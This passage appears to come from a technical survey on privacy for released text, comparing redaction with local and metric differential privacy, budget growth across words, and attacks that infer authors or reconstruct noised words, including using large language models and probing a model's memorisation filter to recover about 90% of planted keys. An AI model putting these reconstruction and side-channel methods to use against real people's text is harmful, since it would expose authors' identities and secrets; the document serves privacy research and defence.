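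A guess about which details could identify an author can also become wrong after the text is released. A remark about the year a school flooded may identify nobody until a local newspaper puts its archive online. Brown and colleagues argue that any claim of privacy based on sanitisation is always out of date for this reason. A new language model that has learned more about regional vocabulary may also draw conclusions from old posts that earlier models missed. Under differential privacy, the bound on the change in an attacker's odds would stay the same.

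Redaction also provides no way to add up the privacy losses from several releases. It shares this weakness with k-anonymity, which failed to protect Marcia's credit score once an attacker compared two tables. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) calls this kind of comparison a composition attack and measures how often it succeeds.

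The researchers drew two samples from each of two census databases, with 5,000 people appearing in both samples. They anonymised each sample separately so that every record matched at least four others. Treating occupation as the secret, they then listed the occupations that both releases allowed for each shared person. This left only one possible occupation for about 12% of the shared people in one database and about 60% in the other. It left four or fewer for more than 60% and about 95%, respectively.

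The attack works because each table publishes the sensitive values exactly and lets the attacker find the group a person belongs to. Redacted text makes this even easier, since it publishes the unmasked words exactly and in order. Suppose one office masks "Brunswick" in its copy of the post, and another masks "Priya" and "March" in a second copy. Anyone with both copies can fill in each gap from the other and recover the whole sentence. Each office may have followed a sensible rule, but neither accounted for the other's release. Two copies sanitised independently by local DP at ε = 1 would have a joint budget of 2, even if neither office knew about the other.

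### What the masks reveal

A mask shows that the tool found something to hide. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues, 2017) describes how an attacker can exploit this in an "exclusion attack". A smart building tracks where people are but withholds the location of anyone in the smokers' lounge, its only sensitive room. If Alice asks where Bob is and gets no answer, she can conclude that he is in the lounge. The same problem arises if a clinic's tool masks "HIV" in letters but never masks "flu". A mask in place of the diagnosis then rules out flu, and the odds of HIV against flu become infinite.

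Doudalis and colleagues propose withholding some non-sensitive records as well. In the version that *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) examines, each non-sensitive record is withheld with probability e^−ε. At ε = 1 this is about 37%, so a sensitive record is only about 2.7 times as likely to be withheld as a non-sensitive one. But Doudalis and colleagues prove their protection only for attackers who know of no correlation between the record and the rest of the data. Words in a letter are strongly correlated, so masking some non-sensitive diagnoses at random would not protect a patient whose letter also lists antiretroviral drugs.

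The form of a mask can reveal more. A placeholder labelled as a medical condition shows that the author mentioned one, and a row of asterisks gives the length of the hidden word. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) examined 11 popular PDF redaction tools in *Story Beyond the Eye*. Two left the text under the black box, where anyone could copy it. The other nine removed the text but preserved at least the approximate width of the gap. An attacker can use that width to rule out many words, although some, such as "martian", "templar" and "mineral", have the same width in Times New Roman.

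PDF files saved from Microsoft Word can leak even more. Word makes tiny corrections to the positions of letters as it moves along a line, and the corrections after a hidden name can depend on the letters in the name. Bland and colleagues found that a redacted file can reveal up to 15.9 of the 19.6 bits of information in a first name and surname from a voter registration database. An attacker can then guess the full name correctly 38% of the time. In plain text, a fixed-length placeholder prevents this kind of leak, but not exclusion attacks.

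### An unknown ceiling

Let A be the author's attribute, R the redacted text and G the attacker's guess. The attacker computes G from R, using general knowledge and perhaps random choices that have nothing to do with this author. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

I(A; G) ≤ I(A; R),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Accuracy has a ceiling too. For each redacted text r, a Bayes-optimal attacker guesses the most probable value of the attribute, and so is right with probability

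Σ_r max_a Pr[a] · Pr[r | a].

Under local DP, ε limits how much Pr[r | a] can vary between attribute values, which puts an upper limit on the sum that can be calculated without knowing how people write. Redaction sets no such limit. Calculating its ceiling would require the probability of every possible redacted text for authors from every city, and all but the shortest texts usually occur only once. An attack shows only that the ceiling is at least as high as the attack's accuracy. GPT-4's 55% on redacted posts means that the ceiling for similar posts is at least about 55%. A 20% result from a weaker model would not have shown that the posts were safe.

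A single phrase can leak a lot of information about an author. Suppose, with invented figures, that a phrase is 1,000 times as likely in a post from Melbourne as in a post from elsewhere, and that an attacker starts with a 1% probability that the post is from Melbourne. Reading the phrase raises the odds from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so this one phrase changes the odds by the most that a sanitiser with ε = 6.9 would allow.

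Less distinctive phrases can have the same effect together. If three phrases are each ten times as likely to come from an author in Melbourne as from one in another city, and occur independently among authors from the same city, they multiply the odds of Melbourne over that city by 1,000. An editor might see no reason to mask any of them. A sanitiser with ε = 6.9 would limit the combined effect of everything in the post to that factor. Redaction sets no such limit, so more phrases can raise the factor, and a remaining phrase that only Melburnians use makes it infinite.

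In *Improving Privacy Benefits of Redaction*, Gusain and Leith (2025) tried to estimate a privacy budget, ε, for redacted text. They trained a neural network to choose words whose removal makes sentences from a sensitive dataset resemble sentences from a harmless one. They then converted each redacted sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and estimated ε from the distance between the two collections of embeddings. By this measure, removing 20–30% of the words brought ε close to zero, whereas an earlier method had to remove almost 80%.

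Gusain and Leith acknowledge that their estimate is not a theoretical guarantee, and argue that nobody can calculate the true distance for realistic text. By the data-processing inequality, embeddings computed from the redacted sentences cannot be further apart than the sentences themselves. An attacker who reads the words may notice differences that the embeddings lose, so even a perfect measurement of the distance between embeddings could give an ε that is too low. Their ε also covers only the two collections of sentences being compared, while local DP would have to cover any two texts.

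### Redacting before differential privacy

Redaction can still be useful in combination with a mechanism that has a guarantee, but the order of the steps matters. Suppose a tool R redacts a text, and a mechanism M that satisfies local DP for whole texts then processes everything that remains. For any two originals t and t′, the redacted versions R(t) and R(t′) are themselves texts. The guarantee of M applies to every pair of texts, so

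Pr[M(R(t)) = z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(R(t′)) = z].

This holds even if the tool misses every name. It covers only the final output, though, so the redacted version must stay private.

Bansal, Chunduru and colleagues (2021) prove more generally, in *Flexible Accuracy for Differential Privacy*, that a step before a private mechanism preserves the guarantee if it always turns neighbouring inputs into neighbouring inputs. A tool that redacts each patient's letter separately meets this condition in the central model, because replacing one letter changes only one redacted letter.

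The condition can fail when the protected unit is a word. "I met Jordan" and "I toured Jordan" differ in one word, but a tool that uses context may label Jordan as a person in the first and a place in the second. The redacted sentences then differ in two words, so a mechanism that protects single words at ε guarantees only 2ε for the pair.

Redacting first can also strengthen the protection of the secrets themselves. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a redaction tool misses a secret with probability γ, and a mechanism applied afterwards protects missed secrets with budget ε, the two together protect the secret with budget ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)). If the tool misses 10% of secrets, a budget of 1 falls to about 0.16, but a budget of 8 falls only to about 5.7. This result averages over the secrets that the tool might process. It does not reduce the budget for the author's home city, which may be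 evident from words that nobody would label as secrets.

### Redacting the output

Redacting text after applying differential privacy is post-processing, so the guarantee survives as long as the redaction tool uses only the differentially private output. If the tool instead finds names in the original and masks the same positions in the noisy text, the pattern of masks depends on the original without any noise. For example, if one original has a name in the seventh position and another does not, a mask there shows with certainty which of the two was the input.

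In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) demonstrate a similar failure in filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data. Their filter blocks any sequence of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that occurs in the data. To simulate a model trained on secrets, they added 1,000 private login keys to the filter. They then recovered about 90% of the keys, piece by piece, by checking which continuations the filter blocked. This took roughly 340,000 queries on average. Differentially private training would not stop this attack, because the filter consults the original data after training.

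### Adding noise only to detected words

Another option is to add noise to the words that the tool detects and release the others unchanged. Like random names, this gives no guarantee for the document, because the output for the hook-turn post always contains "hook turn". It can still give a guarantee for the detected words alone. DP-Fusion has a guarantee of this kind, which limits how much secrets marked in advance can influence a rewritten text.

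Zhao and colleagues discuss selective differential privacy, which requires similar outputs only for datasets that differ in a sensitive part. They note that if a tool could identify every sensitive part, plain redaction would satisfy this definition with ε = 0. Text can therefore satisfy the definition perfectly and still contain every clue to the author's city. They also show that when the tool misses secrets, training a model under this definition can leave those secrets open to extraction.

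### Masking rules computed from the private data

In the central model, a masking rule can weaken the guarantee if it depends on the private documents. Suppose a hospital masks any word that appears in fewer than five of its letters, then publishes differentially private statistics about the redacted letters. Replacing one patient's letter can reduce the count of a word from five to four, and the hospital then masks that word in the four other letters that contain it. The two redacted collections differ in five letters, so a mechanism designed to protect one letter at ε guarantees only 5ε. A letter that contains many such words could affect hundreds of others.

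Debenedetti and colleagues measured how much deduplication, which removes near-copies from a dataset, can weaken a differential privacy guarantee. They added 256 near-copies of one image to a training set, removed duplicates and trained image classifiers with differential privacy. Taking out the original image changed which near-copies remained, so the deduplicated training sets with and without it differed in 256 images. When the analysis of the training step alone gave ε of 1, 1.5 and 3, the true values for the whole system were at least 7.5, 17 and 22.

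The damage to the guarantee is often smaller. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculate it for several common pre-processing steps. For deduplication followed by Laplace noise, ε becomes (1 + p)ε, where p is the largest number of other records that one record can affect. The formula also gives 5ε for the hospital, where p is 4. In the worst case, adding one record makes deduplication remove all the others, so p is as large as the dataset. A hospital can avoid the problem by fixing its masking rule in advance or deriving it from public data.

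The table applies the conditions to each procedure. In every row, an attacker still cannot extract more than the released output contains.

| Procedure | Random | Protects every word | Holds for any background knowledge | Finite total over repeated releases | Guarantee for a whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction alone | No | No | No | No | None |
| Redact each document, then apply DP to all that remains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ε |
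| Apply DP, then redact using only the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ε |
| Apply DP, then redact by consulting the original | In part | No | No | No | None |
| Add noise to detected words and release the rest | In part | No | No | No | None |
| Mask by a rule computed from the private corpus, then apply central DP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the larger ε | Up to (1 + p)ε |

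## Adding noise word by word, and how the budget grows with the length of the text

Redaction leaves clues to an author's attributes because it changes only the words that someone expected to be sensitive. Local DP for single words avoids that choice by randomising every word, but it requires every word in the vocabulary to produce any given output with similar probability, however unrelated the words are. Suppose a sanitiser applies randomised response to a vocabulary of 65,713 words. At ε = 1, it keeps the true word about once in 24,000 times and otherwise picks another word at random. Keeping the true word half the time would require an ε of about 11, and a single word could then multiply an attacker's odds by about 66,000.

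### Metric differential privacy

Most word-level methods avoid this problem by using metric DP, which researchers first developed for location data. A phone can report a position a few streets away from its owner and almost never one on another continent. Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, apply the same idea to words. A mechanism M satisfies metric DP if, for any two words w and w′ and every output word y,

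Pr[M(w) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(w, w′)) · Pr[M(w′) = y].

Here d is a distance between words, usually the distance between their embeddings, which place words with similar uses close together. If every two different words are at distance 1, the inequality is the same as local DP for single words. Otherwise the protection depends on how far apart the two words are. At ε = 1, the probability of any given output can differ by a factor of at most about 1.6 between two words at distance 0.5, and at most about 148 between two words at distance 5.

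An ε from metric DP therefore means little without the distances between words. Feyisetan and colleagues say they do not claim a guarantee in the classical sense. *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2024) surveys word-level studies that test values from 0.125 to 52, with different embeddings and distance measures. Multiplying such a value by the largest distance between any two words in the vocabulary gives an ordinary ε for one word.

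### Adding noise to a word's embedding

The mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues handles each word separately. It looks up the word's embedding, a list of n numbers, and adds a random vector to it. The vector's direction is uniformly random, and its length comes from a Gamma distribution with mean n/ε. The mechanism then releases the word whose embedding is nearest to the sum. This may be the original word.

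At ε = 10, the added noise vector has an average length of 5 if the embeddings have 50 dimensions, and 30 if they have 300. This is one reason studies with high-dimensional embeddings report large values of ε.

The proof of metric DP needs only the triangle inequality. The probability density of reaching a point z from the word w is proportional to e^(−ε·‖z − φ(w)‖), where φ(w) is the word's embedding. Starting from w′ instead changes the distance to z by at most d(w, w′), and therefore the density by a factor of at most e^(ε·d(w, w′)). Replacing z with the nearest word is post-processing, so it preserves the guarantee.

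The mechanism is meant to keep a word's general meaning. In one example from the paper, the replacements for "hockey" included "futsal", "broomball" and "baseballer", at a setting where the average word survived unchanged in only 50 of 1,000 runs. An attacker who sees one of these replacements can't be sure the author wrote "hockey", but can be fairly sure the author wrote about sport. Feyisetan and colleagues acknowledge that the output still releases information about the neighbourhood of the original word.

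Words with few close neighbours get less practical protection, because the nearest word after adding noise is often still the original. *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* (Xu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by stretching the noise from a sphere into an ellipsoid, along the directions in which the embeddings vary most. This makes isolated words more likely to change without increasing the overall scale of the noise. *1-Diffractor* (2024) sorts words into one-dimensional lists and applies noise along each list, which is much faster than searching a space with hundreds of dimensions.

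### Sampling a replacement by similarity

Other methods skip the noisy embedding and draw the replacement directly from the vocabulary. They use the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy that gives better-scoring outputs exponentially higher probabilities. SanText, which Yue, Du and colleagues (2021) introduce in *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization*, replaces the word x with y with probability

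Pr[M(x) = y] = C_x · e^(−ε·d(x, y)/2),

where C_x makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent contains ε/2 because changing the input word affects the probability twice, once through the distance to y and once through C_x. Each effect contributes a factor of at most e^(ε·d/2).

Suppose a vocabulary has three words on a line, with "tram" at 0, "train" at 1 and "pancake" at 6. At ε = 2, SanText keeps "tram" 73% of the time, changes it to "train" 27% of the time and almost never changes it to "pancake". If an attacker sees "tram" in the output, an original "tram" was about 2.7 times as likely to produce it as an original "train", and about 300 times as likely as an original "pancake". The author can plausibly claim to have written "train", but the attacker can still infer that the word was about public transport.

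SanText can calculate all its probabilities in advance. On one collection of film reviews, it took about 2 minutes, while the mechanism that adds noise to embeddings took 117 minutes.

*A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2022) presents CusText, which restricts the choice of replacement words further. CusText divides the vocabulary into groups of similar words, with 20 words per group in the main experiments, and replaces each word only with a member of its own group. Within a group, it satisfies ordinary ε-differential privacy. But Chen and colleagues count two words as neighbours only if they share a group, and each output word reveals the original word's group with certainty.

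The vocabulary has 65,713 words, so there are about 3,286 groups. If all words were equally likely, identifying one would take about 16 bits, and knowing its group would provide 11.7 of them, even at ε = 0. If a group contained only Melbourne suburbs, every output from it would reveal the city.

The small groups also explain much of the method's usefulness. At ε = 1, a classifier working on CusText's output judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50%, the rate expected by chance, for SanText at a comparable privacy level.

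### From one word to an attribute

These mechanisms make it hard to tell which word was in a particular position. But an attribute of the author can affect the words in dozens of positions, and an attacker can combine the evidence from all of them.

Suppose 25 words in a post each carry the same yes-or-no fact about the author, and a sanitiser applies randomised response to each one at ε = 1. An attacker who reads only one word is right 73% of the time, as the guarantee for that word allows. An attacker who takes a majority vote of all 25 is right about 99.3% of the time, because the vote is wrong only if at least 13 of the words are false.

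The mechanism meets its privacy guarantee for every word, but the word budgets add up to 25 for the whole post, and a document budget of that size permits almost perfect accuracy.

Real words rarely state an attribute so directly, but weak signals add up too. Suppose each word, before any noise, points to the correct answer 60% of the time, independently of the others. Randomised response at ε = 1 reduces this to 54.6%. A majority vote is then right about 68% of the time with 25 words and about 90% with 187. Words in real text are not independent, so the evidence may grow more slowly, but an attacker can also give more weight to informative words.

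Feyisetan and colleagues designed their mechanism for users who each contribute one word, such as a survey answer, and did not try to extend the theoretical protection to everything a user writes. They do prove a guarantee for longer strings, in which the permitted factor for two texts of the same length is e^(ε·D), where D is the sum of the distances between the words in each position. If the texts differ in 50 positions by an average distance of 2, D is 100.

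This sum can make a budget look smaller than it is. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) compares "Today I feel great" with "I feel great today". Moving one word changes the word at all four positions. In a nine-word version that also mentions getting a coffee, the same move changes all nine. With a distance of 1 at each position and ε = 1, the permitted factor rises from about 55 to about 8,100, although the difference in style is the same. The stated ε stays at 1 because only the total distance grows.

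### The first tests against adaptive attackers

Mattern and colleagues also argued that earlier evaluations had used weak attackers. Researchers typically trained an attacker on original texts and then tested it on noised ones. This static attacker was not trained on the strange word choices the noise produces. An adaptive attacker runs the public sanitiser on other texts and trains on the results.

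They collected film reviews by ten IMDb users and business reviews by ten Yelp users, then trained classifiers based on the language model BERT to identify who wrote each review. They scored the classifiers on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect identification. The table gives their results for the embedding-noise mechanism on the IMDb reviews.

| ε per unit of distance | Author, static attacker | Author, adaptive attacker | Sentiment, classifier trained on noised text |
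|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Noise strong enough to hide the author from the adaptive attacker also removed most of the sentiment. Testing with only the static attacker would have made the mechanism look good. The adaptive attacker did less well on the Yelp reviews, scoring 0.32 at ε = 6 and 0.68 at ε = 12, compared with 0.80 on the originals.

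The noised text was also hard to read. At ε = 8, about one word in six changed its part of speech, for instance from a noun to an adjective. Mattern and colleagues proposed paraphrasing with a language model instead, which lets a mechanism change sentence structure and length.

### The budget of a whole review

Later researchers began fixing a budget for the whole document first and dividing it among the words. In *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026) do this for 10,000 Trustpilot reviews, which average 52 words, and 10,000 Yelp reviews, which average 187. Multiplying these averages by 0.1, 1 and 5 gives document budgets of 5.2, 52 and 260 for Trustpilot, and 18.7, 187 and 935 for Yelp.

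At distance 1, an ε of 0.1 per word lets each word change an attacker's odds by only about 11%, but over 52 words the odds can change by a factor of e^5.2, or about 181. That allows an attacker to guess an attribute with two equally likely values correctly 99.45% of the time. The smallest Yelp budget allows a factor of about 130 million.

These figures assume that no two words are more than 1 apart. The experiments use the mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues, which does not limit the distance between words to 1, and the privacy budget grows with that distance. If some words were 5 apart, the budget of 5.2 could become 26.

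When the bound is loose, differential privacy does not rule out a successful attack, but this does not show that any attack succeeds. The true leakage may be far smaller, because the bound covers the worst pair of texts and the most revealing output, and most reviews are far from that worst case. Finding out how much real attackers learn requires measurements.

Meisenbacher and colleagues tested 180 combinations of five ways of dividing a text into words and phrases, six ways of sharing out the budget, two datasets and three budgets. Their attackers were classifiers based on DeBERTa, a relatively small language model. On Trustpilot the classifiers predicted the author's gender, and on Yelp they predicted which of ten people had written the review. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of guesses that are correct with the share of true cases found. The scores are for budgets divided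 evenly within each text, averaged over the five ways of dividing the text.

| Reviews | Document budget | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | No noise | 72.1% | 72.1% | 98.2% |
| Trustpilot | 5.2 | 44.2% | 56.7% | 77.9% |
| Trustpilot | 52 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 84.4% |
| Trustpilot | 260 | 65.1% | 65.5% | 96.4% |
| Yelp | No noise | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.8% |
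| Yelp | 18.7 | 14.6% | 77.5% | 48.1% |
| Yelp | 187 | 30.8% | 81.4% | 49.7% |
| Yelp | 935 | 72.8% | 88.8% | 84.4% |

On Trustpilot, the mechanism hid gender much better than its bound guarantees. At a budget of 5.2, the adaptive attacker scored 56.7% on gender, not far above guessing, and the sentiment classifier still scored 77.9%. A budget of 52 gave about the same result, even though it guarantees almost nothing. A stronger attacker might extract more from the reviews, so these results don't establish that they are safe. The attackers also scored only 72.1% on the original reviews, so there was less to hide.

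The Yelp results are worse for privacy. At the smallest budget, the sentiment classifier scored exactly 48.1% in every run with an even split, probably because it gave every review the same label. The noise had removed even the basic message of whether the author liked the business, but the adaptive attacker still scored 77.5% at naming the author. Only about 1% of the names and other identifiers that a detection tool found in the originals survived, so counting surviving identifiers would not have revealed this privacy risk.

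Two sanitisers with the same nominal document budget can also leak very different amounts, depending on how they divide it among words. One method, YAKE, gives more noise to words it scores as likely keywords. On Yelp at the same budget of 18.7, it raised the adaptive attacker's score from 77.5% to 88.7% and the static attacker's from 14.6% to 57.5%. The average sentiment score also rose, to 67.8%.

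### Function words and other unchanged text

Some of this leakage may come from words that received no noise. Meisenbacher and colleagues add no noise to stopwords (common words such as "I", "there" and "for"), except for some that fall inside longer phrases. In "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn", a standard stopword list would leave "I", "there", "for" and "a" unchanged. These words reveal little about the topic, but how people use them is a familiar clue to authorship. They could explain how the attacker identified Yelp authors from reviews that had lost their sentiment, although the experiment did not test this separately.

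If a method leaves stopwords unchanged, the document has no finite budget under local DP. The same is true when a tool adds noise only to the words it detects. The stated budget applies at most to the words that received noise, and only when the two texts being compared have the same unchanged words.

Other methods make similar exceptions. SanText+, a variant of SanText, treats the rarest 90% of a vocabulary as sensitive and usually leaves the rest unchanged. In the sentiment experiment by Yue and colleagues, this exempted the 1,472 most common words and about 98% of stopwords. The sanitiser kept each of these words with probability 0.7 and otherwise replaced it with a word from the sensitive list. Any common word in the output must therefore be the original.

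These exceptions account for much of the improvement in usefulness. At ε = 1, classifiers judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 51% of the time with SanText and 78% with SanText+. Yue and colleagues present the exceptions as a sensible way to concentrate protection on the words that matter. That is reasonable if the aim is to hide rare words, but attribute inference can use common words too.

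CusText+, a variant of CusText, keeps all stopwords, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these words might help an attacker infer others. In their experiments, they also keep any word missing from the vocabulary, except numbers, so an unusual surname or the name of a small suburb could pass through unchanged.

Mattern and colleagues tested another mechanism with a vocabulary limited to about 10,000 words, excluding stopwords. They left all other words unchanged to keep the output readable. On the IMDb reviews, the adaptive attacker scored 0.97 or 0.98 at every ε from 0.5 to 8, almost the same as on the originals. The score probably varied so little with ε because so much of the text never received noise.

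### Length and word order

A mechanism that replaces each word with exactly one word also reveals the length of the original text. Mattern and colleagues point out that this alone rules out differential privacy between texts of different lengths. A nine-word text always produces a nine-word output, which a ten-word text can never produce, so pure differential privacy fails at any finite ε. The relaxed version requires δ = 1, as it does for redaction. The proofs avoid the problem by comparing only texts of equal length.

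Replacing individual words also leaves their order unchanged. A writer who likes long sentences with several subordinate clauses will still have long sentences after the replacement, and Mattern and colleagues cite earlier work identifying authors from sentence structure alone.

In *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy*, Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2024) propose a partial remedy. Their method treats common phrases of two or three words as single units, so it can replace a phrase with one word or one word with a phrase. It also divides the budget among fewer units. Counting the comma, "I think, therefore I am" has six units if each word is separate, but only four if "I think" and "therefore I" count as phrases. With a document budget of 10, each unit receives 2.5 instead of 1.67.

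The output can now vary in length, but only within limits, so an attacker can still tell a ten-word text from a 200-word text with certainty. The ten-word text has at most ten units and produces at most 30 words, while the 200-word text has at least 67 units and produces at least 67 words.

### Budgets that depend on the private text

The composition rule lets each new budget depend on earlier outputs, but not on the private text itself. Yet five of the six methods that Meisenbacher and colleagues tested set their budgets by scoring the words of the original text, then use the composition rule to calculate a total for the document.

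To see what can go wrong, suppose two texts each contain two yes-or-no words, and the sanitiser applies randomised response with a total budget of 4. The first text is "yes, yes", and the scoring method gives each word a budget of 2. The second is "no, no", and the method gives the first word 4 and the second 0.

The first text produces the output "yes, yes" with probability 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.776. The second produces it with probability 0.018 × 0.5, or about 0.009. The ratio is about 86, but differential privacy at ε = 4 allows at most e^4, or about 55. The procedure as a whole therefore does not satisfy it, even though the budgets add up to 4 in both texts.

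A word that is the same in both texts can also leak information this way. If its budget is 4 in one text and 0 in the other, the amount of noise added to it depends on what the author wrote elsewhere. The metric DP bound assigns that position a distance of zero, so it allows no difference between the two texts in the output distribution there.

An even split avoids most of this problem, because it depends only on the number of words. A sanitiser could also set budgets by position, or using only the words it has already released. A public table of word importance would not help, because the sanitiser would still have to read the private text to look up each word.

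### What word-level methods offer

Despite these gaps, word-level methods have practical advantages. Mattern and colleagues note that these methods need much less computation than deep-learning methods and no retraining for each new group of authors. A person can run one on their own device before sending anything and adjust the noise with a single number. The output is ordinary text that existing software can read.

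There is also some evidence of protection. Feyisetan and colleagues tested an auditor, a program that tries to tell whether someone's search queries helped to train a model. It succeeded every time with the original queries and with queries scrambled by two older methods. With their mechanism, it did no better than guessing at ε = 23 or below, but was 75% accurate at ε = 52. In the Yelp reviews with the smallest budget, the noise also reduced a static attacker's score from 94.4% to 14.6%. That may help against someone who runs an existing classifier on a large collection of posts without adapting it.

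The guarantee fits best where each person contributes a single word, as in the setting Feyisetan and colleagues had in mind. For example, a survey might ask for one word about an employer, and the mechanism would add noise to every possible answer. An attacker would have no other words from the same person to combine with that one, so the budget for the word is also the budget for everything the answer reveals about its author.

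## Recovering the original words from noised text

A word-level mechanism may replace "tram" with "train", but the rest of the sentence still contains clues to the original word. Several groups have measured how many original words an attacker can recover, a task known as reconstruction. Their results reveal a lot about how weak word-level budgets are in practice, but less about attribute inference.

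### The best guess about one word

Suppose an attacker sees one noised word, y. For each candidate original x, two things matter: how common x is, and how likely the mechanism is to turn x into y. The best guess is the word that maximises

Pr[x] · Pr[y | x].

*On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that no other rule recovers more words from the same information. The attacker knows Pr[y | x] because the mechanism is public, and can estimate Pr[x] by counting words in similar texts.

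In the earlier SanText example, an original "tram" was about 2.7 times as likely as an original "train" to produce the output "tram". If people write "train" ten times as often as "tram", an attacker who sees "tram" should still guess "train", and that guess has about a 79% chance of being right.

Older attacks used only part of this information. One chose the word whose embedding was closest to the output and ignored how common each word was. Another masked the noised word and used a language model to fill the gap, so it ignored the noised word itself.

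### Using the rest of the sentence

An attacker usually also sees the noised words around y. Call them c. Because the mechanism adds noise to each word separately, the best guess now maximises

Pr[x] · Pr[y | x] · Pr[c | x].

If the noised surroundings are 20 times as likely around "tram" as around "train", the probability of "tram" rises from 21% to about 85%.

Almost every noised context occurs only once, so Pr[c | x] can't be estimated by counting. Tong and colleagues replace it with the score of a BERT-based classifier. The classifier compares a noised sentence with a copy in which a candidate word replaces y, and predicts whether the candidate was the original word. To save time, the attack runs the classifier only on the ten candidates that rank highest without context.

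They tested the attacks on film reviews, news articles, question-and-paragraph pairs and Yelp reviews. For each collection they sanitised 20,000 sentences with CusText+ or SanText+, and gave the attacker another 1,000 unsanitised sentences from the same source.

On the film reviews (SST-2), with CusText+ at ε = 4, the attack with context recovered 50.3% of the words. Tong and colleagues report this as a 46.4% improvement on the best earlier attack. That is a relative improvement, so the earlier attack recovered about 34%, or about 16 percentage points less. If the improvement were 46.4 percentage points, the earlier attack would have recovered only about 4%, less than the 5% expected from choosing at random among the 20 words in a CusText group.

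Context contributed little of this gain, since the attack without context already improved on the earlier attack by 39.2%. Context helped more when the noise was stronger. With SanText+ at ε = 2, the estimated best success rate was 30.1% higher with context than without.

The amount of noise mattered far more. Against SanText+, the attack without context recovered 18% of the words in the film reviews at ε = 2 and 84% at ε = 3.2. At the higher value, the mechanism leaves most words unchanged, so an attacker who guesses that the original word is the one in the output is usually right.

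The attacker also needs suitable texts to learn from. When Tong and colleagues trained the new attacks on film reviews and used them against the question-and-paragraph pairs, the attacks did only about as well as the old ones.

### Asking a language model for the original

General-purpose language models have learned a lot about which words go together. In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave such models an example of a noised text with its original, then asked them to reconstruct other noised passages.

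They used 284 passages of 64 words from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, which the models had probably seen in training. They noised each passage with the mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues at an ε of 4, 8 or 12 per word.

In their main result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 94% of passages at ε = 12. A success means that the model restored at least one name, place, date or similar item that the noise had removed. Claude restored 56% of all such items. The table gives each model's success rate, with the share of items restored in brackets.

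| Model | ε = 12 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 72% (23%) | 44% (8%) | 4% (0.3%) |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 82% (32%) | 60% (12%) | 6% (0.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 91% (47%) | 65% (17%) | 6% (0.7%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93% (57%) | 79% (29%) | 12% (1.5%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% (56%) | 77% (27%) | 9% (1.0%) |

Some of this recovery must come from what the model memorised in training. At ε = 8, the noise removed the host city, the venue, and the name and song of the previous year's winner from a passage about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest, but left "eurovision", "song" and "2014". GPT-4 restored all four details. It could not have worked out the winner's name from the remaining words alone. With a private message, a model would have less memorised material to draw on.

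Pang and colleagues also trained smaller open models on 8,000 pairs of noised and original texts. At ε = 12, one of them, OPT-6.7B, restored about 19% of the items in Wikipedia passages from its original training data and about 18% in passages it had never seen. This suggests that these models relied little on memorised passages. The commercial models could not be tested this way because their training data are secret, so nobody knows how much of the 94% depends on memorisation.

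The study also covers DP-Prompt, which paraphrases a text with a language model and controls the randomness with a temperature setting rather than a stated ε. The highest success rate against it was 34%, but this does not mean that it protected the passages better, because the measure ignores items that survive sanitisation and the paraphrases kept most items. In the Eurovision example, the paraphrase still named the host city, the winner and her song.

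### Effects on identifying the author

In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher and colleagues asked instead whether restoring a noised text makes its author easier to identify. They criticised Tong and colleagues for testing only two mechanisms and for applying the same ε to every word, which gives longer texts larger budgets. In their own work, they gave every document in a collection the same total budget.

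The researchers tested SanText+, the embedding-noise mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues, a variant of that mechanism with elliptical noise, and 1-Diffractor. They applied these to Yelp reviews by ten authors, emails by 28 Enron employees and posts by 50 authors on a mental health forum. Language models then tried to restore the originals from the noised texts, given three example pairs.

The table shows how often a classifier named the right author before and after GPT-4o mini restored the texts. As in the earlier tests, only the adaptive attacker was trained on texts processed the same way as the target. Without noise, the classifier was right for 95% of the Yelp reviews and 38% of the Enron emails.

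| Texts and mechanism | Document budget | Static, before → after | Adaptive, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, embedding noise | 208 | 20% → 11% | 74% → 26% |
| Yelp, embedding noise | 4,172 | 56% → 52% | 84% → 77% |
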